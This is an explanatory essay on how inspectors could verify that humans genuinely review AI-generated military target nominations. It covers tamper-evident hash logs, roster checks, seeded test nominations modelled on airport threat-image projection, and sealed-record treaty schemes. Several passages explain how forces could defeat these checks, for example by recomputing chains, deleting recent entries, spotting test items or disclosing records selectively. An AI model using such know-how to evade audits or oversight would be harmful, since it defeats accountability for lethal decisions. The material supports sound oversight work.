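A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, called its hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. To chain a log, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

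Suppose entry 40 records a 20-second approval, and an officer changes it to 200 seconds after the strike kills a family. This changes the entry's hash. Each later hash depends on the one before it, so those change too. An inspector who copied the log's last hash the evening before the edit would see that it no longer matches the log.

If nobody outside the force has a copy, the officer can recalculate the whole chain and leave no trace. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) therefore argues that tampering can't be detected in a log nobody audits. Auditors also have to compare their copies, in case the force has shown them different versions.

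A simple chain can also miss deletions at the end of the log. The software in *PerceptFence* (2026), which controls what AI assistants see on a shared screen, detects edited or reordered entries but accepts a log whose last entries are missing. A force could exploit this by deleting the latest entries after a disastrous strike. *Mandato* (2026), a system for restricting what AI agents may do, addresses this with periodic checkpoints that carry an outside time stamp. If an outside inspector received the log's latest hash every ten minutes, the force could delete at most ten minutes of entries without detection.

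Auditors can check that an entry belongs to the log without receiving the whole log. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, explains that software can hash the entries in pairs, then hash the resulting hashes in pairs, and continue until a single hash covers everything. To prove that an entry is in the log, the force shows that entry and a few of the other hashes. Crosby and Wallach needed only 3 kilobytes to do this for a log of 80 million events, compared with 800 megabytes for an ordinary hash chain.

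Hashing log entries does not make them true. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that protects entries written before an attacker takes over the logging machine, but not those written afterwards. Crosby and Wallach also accept that a malicious user could "insert garbage". If a console records 200 seconds when the officer took 20, the false entry still gets a valid hash.

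An accurate log of review time doesn't prove attention, because an officer can leave a satellite image open while reading messages on another screen. The European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems, treats record-keeping and human oversight as separate duties, and *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that logging alone does not satisfy the oversight duty.

### Do the hours add up?

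An inspector can use the staffing roster to catch a false log without any cryptography. Five reviewers working ten hours have 5 × 10 × 3,600 = 180,000 person-seconds between them. If they approve 1,200 targets, they can spend an average of at most 150 seconds on each. A log showing an average of ten minutes would have to be false, because those reviews would take 200 hours of work and the reviewers were on duty for a total of 50.

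The average falls to 90 seconds if reviewers spent 75% of their shift reviewing and also rejected 300 nominations. If the logged review times add up to more time than the reviewers had, there may be an innocent explanation, such as reviewers opening several nominations at once, but it would still mean that the log overstates the time they spent reviewing.

This check can prove that reviews were short but not that they were long, since the five reviewers could have approved everything in the first hour. The inspector also has to count any hours the team spent on the list before the war. A force could pad the roster with people who never reviewed anything, so the inspector should compare the roster with log-ins and building entry records.

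Outsiders can sometimes make a rough estimate of the average review time. Satellite images and groups such as Airwars provide partial counts of strikes, and officials sometimes disclose how many people work in a targeting cell. If every strike needed that cell's approval, the known strikes set a minimum for the number of approvals and therefore a maximum for the average review time.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

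In a seeded test, the inspector slips a nomination known to be wrong into the queue and sees whether the reviewer rejects it. Airports have used this method for years. Software inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags, and records whether the screener notices.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these insertions, seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores on the fake images with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between two screeners, had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test.

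Screeners caught 79% of the covert items, a lower rate than for the inserted fake images, which were easier, so the scores are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons get through. The scores also take time to collect, because an airport needed about 100 images per screener for a first indication of who was weak, and an average of 214 to 481 before the score was reliable enough to justify consequences for an individual.

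Some of the fakes are also easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 inserted images, and about a third looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the images where the software had placed the item among loose things in a tray, but only 8% of those where the item was placed in a bag. A military would have the same problem if its seeds had a recognisable format or lacked the clutter of a real target folder.

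Regularly inserting test cases can also show when reviewers' performance declines. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation-security research, describes a study of inserted images in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. A targeting cell could compare how often its reviewers catch the test cases early and late in a shift, and on quiet and busy days.

Who runs the test affects the result. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, compared covert tests by local airport staff with the same tests by teams from the Transportation Security Administration's headquarters. At passenger checkpoints, the local tests consistently showed higher detection rates. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, which may have warned the screeners. At another, a screener said staff often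 recognised the test because the testers reused the same bag.

A separate team of headquarters inspectors told each airport's security director about a test just before it began, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, before word could spread. Fortune (2015) reported that undercover testers from Homeland Security, the agency's parent department, got weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 trials. Those tests differed from the European ones, so the failure rates aren't comparable. Still, a commander who has seen only the results of friendly tests should expect worse results from a hard one.

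### How many seeds are enough?

Suppose an inspector wants to show that a team catches more than 90% of wrong nominations. A team that catches exactly 90% would have a 4.7% chance (0.9^29) of rejecting all 29 seeds, and a worse team would have a smaller chance. If the team rejects all 29, the inspector can therefore be 95% confident that its catch rate exceeds 90%. With 28 seeds, the chance would be 5.2%, which is too high for 95% confidence.

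| Catch rate to demonstrate, with 95% confidence | Seeds if reviewers reject all of them | Seeds if reviewers approve one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The inspector must fix the number in advance, because a team that fails with 29 seeds and keeps getting new sets until it passes has proved much less.

At the 2.9% insertion rate of the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, 29 seeds would need a queue of about 1,000 nominations. A force as busy as the American one in Iran might handle that many in a day. At ten minutes each, the reviewers would spend just under five hours on the seeds. But the result describes only the team as a whole. If ten people share the seeds, each gets about three, and someone who catches only half of all errors has a one-in-eight chance of rejecting all three.

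The calculation also assumes that the seeds resemble real errors. If all 29 had been women wrongly marked as militants, B.'s check for a male voice would have rejected every one. The inspector would have reported a catch rate above 90%, even though the same check would have approved every misidentified man. Useful seeds for Gaza would have included a man who had taken over a militant's phone. Those for Iran would have included an old military record for a building that recent images showed was a school.

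Investigations of past mistakes are the best source of errors to seed in a test of reviewers, but they cover only the mistakes that somebody discovered. Suppose the seeded errors represent half of a team's real errors, and the team catches 96% of that half but only 10% of the other half. Its true catch rate is 53%, but it has a reasonable chance of passing the test.

A reviewer could also pass the test by rejecting every nomination. The inspector therefore needs to include some nominations that are well established as correct, and should report how many of those the reviewers rejected.

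### Keeping a seed from being struck

An airport screener who misses a fake gun harms nobody, because the gun exists only on the screen. The system described in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) shows the screener a message immediately after a missed fake. When screeners at Buser's airport caught a fake, they had to examine the bag again without it, in case the bag also held a real threat.

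In a live target queue, a seeded false target that reviewers miss could kill people unless something reliably stops it. One safeguard is a separate gate between the reviewers and the staff who plan strikes. The gate should hold a list of genuine nominations and release only those. If it instead blocked a list of seeds, a clerk who forgot to add one could cause a strike on a target the testers knew was false. With a list of genuine nominations, the same mistake would only delay a real strike. The gate should also stay shut if it loses its connection to the list.

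As a second barrier, the coordinates that the software would send to a weapon could be those of an empty firing range, whatever location the reviewer saw. The system should tell the reviewer that the target was a seed as soon as they decide, and delete every copy, because an analyst elsewhere might otherwise find the false nomination and treat it as intelligence. Seeds should describe invented people, and should not be used in air defence or other urgent queues, where time spent on a fake could lead to deaths.

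A more cautious force could replay old nominations on a copy of the system with no connection to weapons. This is the safest option, but the reviewers would know it was a test and would probably take more care. A reasonable compromise would be to start with replays and add seeds to the live system only after the gate had stopped every deliberate failure in trials.

### What can rejection rates show?

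If reviewers reject 20 of 1,000 nominations, the low rate could mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewers approve almost anything. An independent estimate of the error rate helps to separate the two explanations. If 2% of the nominations were wrong, the reviewers might have caught them all. If 10% were wrong, they caught at most 20 of 100, even if every rejection was correct:

highest possible catch rate = rejection rate / error rate

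A high rejection rate is also ambiguous, since it may reflect bad software or reviewers who reject good nominations. If legislators treated it as proof of careful review, a force could raise it by adding obviously bad nominations to the queue.

Changes in the rejection rate may be more informative than its level. In Gaza, officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold on days when targets ran short. The software would then have marked people with lower scores, so careful reviewers should have rejected a larger share. If the military's records showed no change in the rejection rate on those days, that would be good evidence that reviewers were not responding to the quality of the nominations.

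### Who could inspect?

Commanders should check the records routinely because they can see them first and slow the queue the same day. But they are poor judges of their own conduct. Central Command kept the investigation of the Minab strike after receiving it, and GAO's comparison suggests that even a well-meaning local tester may get overly favorable results.

Inspectors general are more independent, and some already run covert tests. *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016) reports that Homeland Security's inspector general carried out eight covert testing audits of airport screening between 2004 and June 2016. The Pentagon's inspector general could run similar tests with target nominations. However, US law lets the defense secretary block that office's work on sensitive operations for national security reasons, but requires the secretary to explain why to Congress. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection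 Center of Excellence would have relevant expertise, though Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Trump administration wanted to close it and needed Congress to change the law first.

Legislators with clearance can demand records and withhold money. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions they could put to Pentagon officials about AI targeting. Few legislators have time to examine logs, but GAO could do it for them. Its airport report shows how this might work. GAO gave Congress a classified version in January 2019, then published a version in April that reported that the local tests were unreliable but omitted the weapon detection rates.

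An inspection also needs someone with the power to act on its findings. GAO found that since 2015 headquarters inspectors had submitted nine airport security weaknesses to a new process for fixing them, and that by September 2018 the process had formally resolved none of them.

Courts can order a government to produce records, but usually years later and only if the case survives claims of secrecy and immunity. Allies have more leverage before a strike. A country that supplies intelligence or lends an air base could demand regular seeded tests in return, though it may hesitate to ask for a standard that its own forces don't meet. Human Rights Watch wants states to develop common good practice on auditing, reporting and reviews after military action, which allies could then ask for. No treaty body has the power to inspect how a force reviews its targets.

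### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. A treaty body would check after an attack whether a person had controlled it, without collecting military secrets. Gubrud and Altmann proposed this because they considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no hidden autonomous mode.

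The scheme works as follows:

1. The operator and the commander each have a physical key containing an identity code, and the weapon can't operate without the keys.
2. The control console records what the operator saw, the commands, and video of the operator's hands and screen. The state keeps this record.
3. A sealed "glass box", whose design is public, stores a hash of the record with the time of the command to attack. The console also sends these to a second box on the weapon.
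4. The second box records when the weapon fired. The command must come first, or it could not have caused the shot.
5. Inspectors from the treaty body regularly collect the hashes and times and check that the boxes work.
6. If an attack looks suspicious, the state produces its record, and the inspectors check it against the hash they already hold.

The treaty body would never see most of the records, but the state could not alter a record later without breaking the match. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove which person gave a command. Someone could borrow someone else's key, or press a button whenever a computer told them to.

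The scheme seals data from just before and during the commands to select and attack a target, which might show only an operator's last few seconds. To verify review times for decision-support systems, the record would have to start when a reviewer first opened the nomination at headquarters, and each later approval would have to be linked to it. The paper does set a demanding standard for what the record should show. Commanders would need enough information to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment", and would have to hold fire if they lacked it.

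Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, written with Altmann, added random inspections as a possible measure. Later proposals use similar methods for commercial AI. *Mandato*, for example, stores hashes of sensitive details so that a company can reveal the details to an auditor later. Researchers have also developed cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular output, but these can be slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a 2024 result in which one proof took 803 seconds for a fairly small language model. Such a proof could show which software nominated a target, but not whether anyone checked the nomination.

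### Secrecy, selective disclosure and lost records

Hashes reduce the conflict between secrecy and inspection but don't remove it. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that a leak of the treaty body's database would reveal only "strings of gibberish". But the database would also hold the time of every attack command, so an enemy could learn how often a force attacked and when it was busiest. Short records also need extra protection, because if a hash covered only a review time in seconds, anyone could hash every number from 1 to 1,000 and find the match. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

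A force can also mislead people with genuine records by choosing which ones to release, and it would presumably choose the good reviews. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon gave public assurances that soon looked wrong, as Just Security's *Questions to Investigate U.S. Drone Strike in Kabul* (2021) noted.

The inspector should choose which records to check at random from a complete list of hashes. If the force had altered or destroyed 5% of its records, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the list is complete, so the inspector should also compare it with known strikes. A strike with no matching entry would suggest that someone had bypassed the log.

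Records can be lost in war without anyone intending to hide them, for example when a missile hits a headquarters or a unit loses its connection for days. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop whoever holds digital records from destroying them. A surviving hash proves that a record once existed but can't be used to recover it, so a force should copy its logs to a distant site whenever it has a connection. It should also have to explain every gap. A documented attack could plausibly explain the loss of one night's records, but not the loss of only the records of strikes that killed civilians.

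### One's own forces and an adversary's

A government inspecting its own forces can use all of these methods. Its inspectors can read the original logs, interview reviewers in private, plant false nominations in the target queue, and compare the results with the roster. No adversary would let foreign inspectors plant false nominations, and few would let them read its intelligence. Foreign inspectors would have to rely mainly on sealed hashes, any records the adversary agreed to open, and their own country's satellite images.

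Arms-control treaties have worked best when inspectors could count or measure something. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm, and that AI has no equivalent. Satellites can detect missile silos and bomb craters, but they can't measure how long an officer looked at a file. An adversary could also run an unregistered control room alongside the one it showed inspectors.

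Legal powers to inspect don't always help. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" at short notice, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that none has taken place. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and states have violated it.

Gubrud argued that sealed records, combined with inspections and intelligence, would make cheating too risky. That may be true for a state that wants to prove its innocence after a disputed attack, but it is less convincing for one that expects to gain from faster strikes and can blame missing records on the war. A treaty on review times would therefore be hard to enforce against a determined adversary, but a government can start testing its own reviewers without a treaty.
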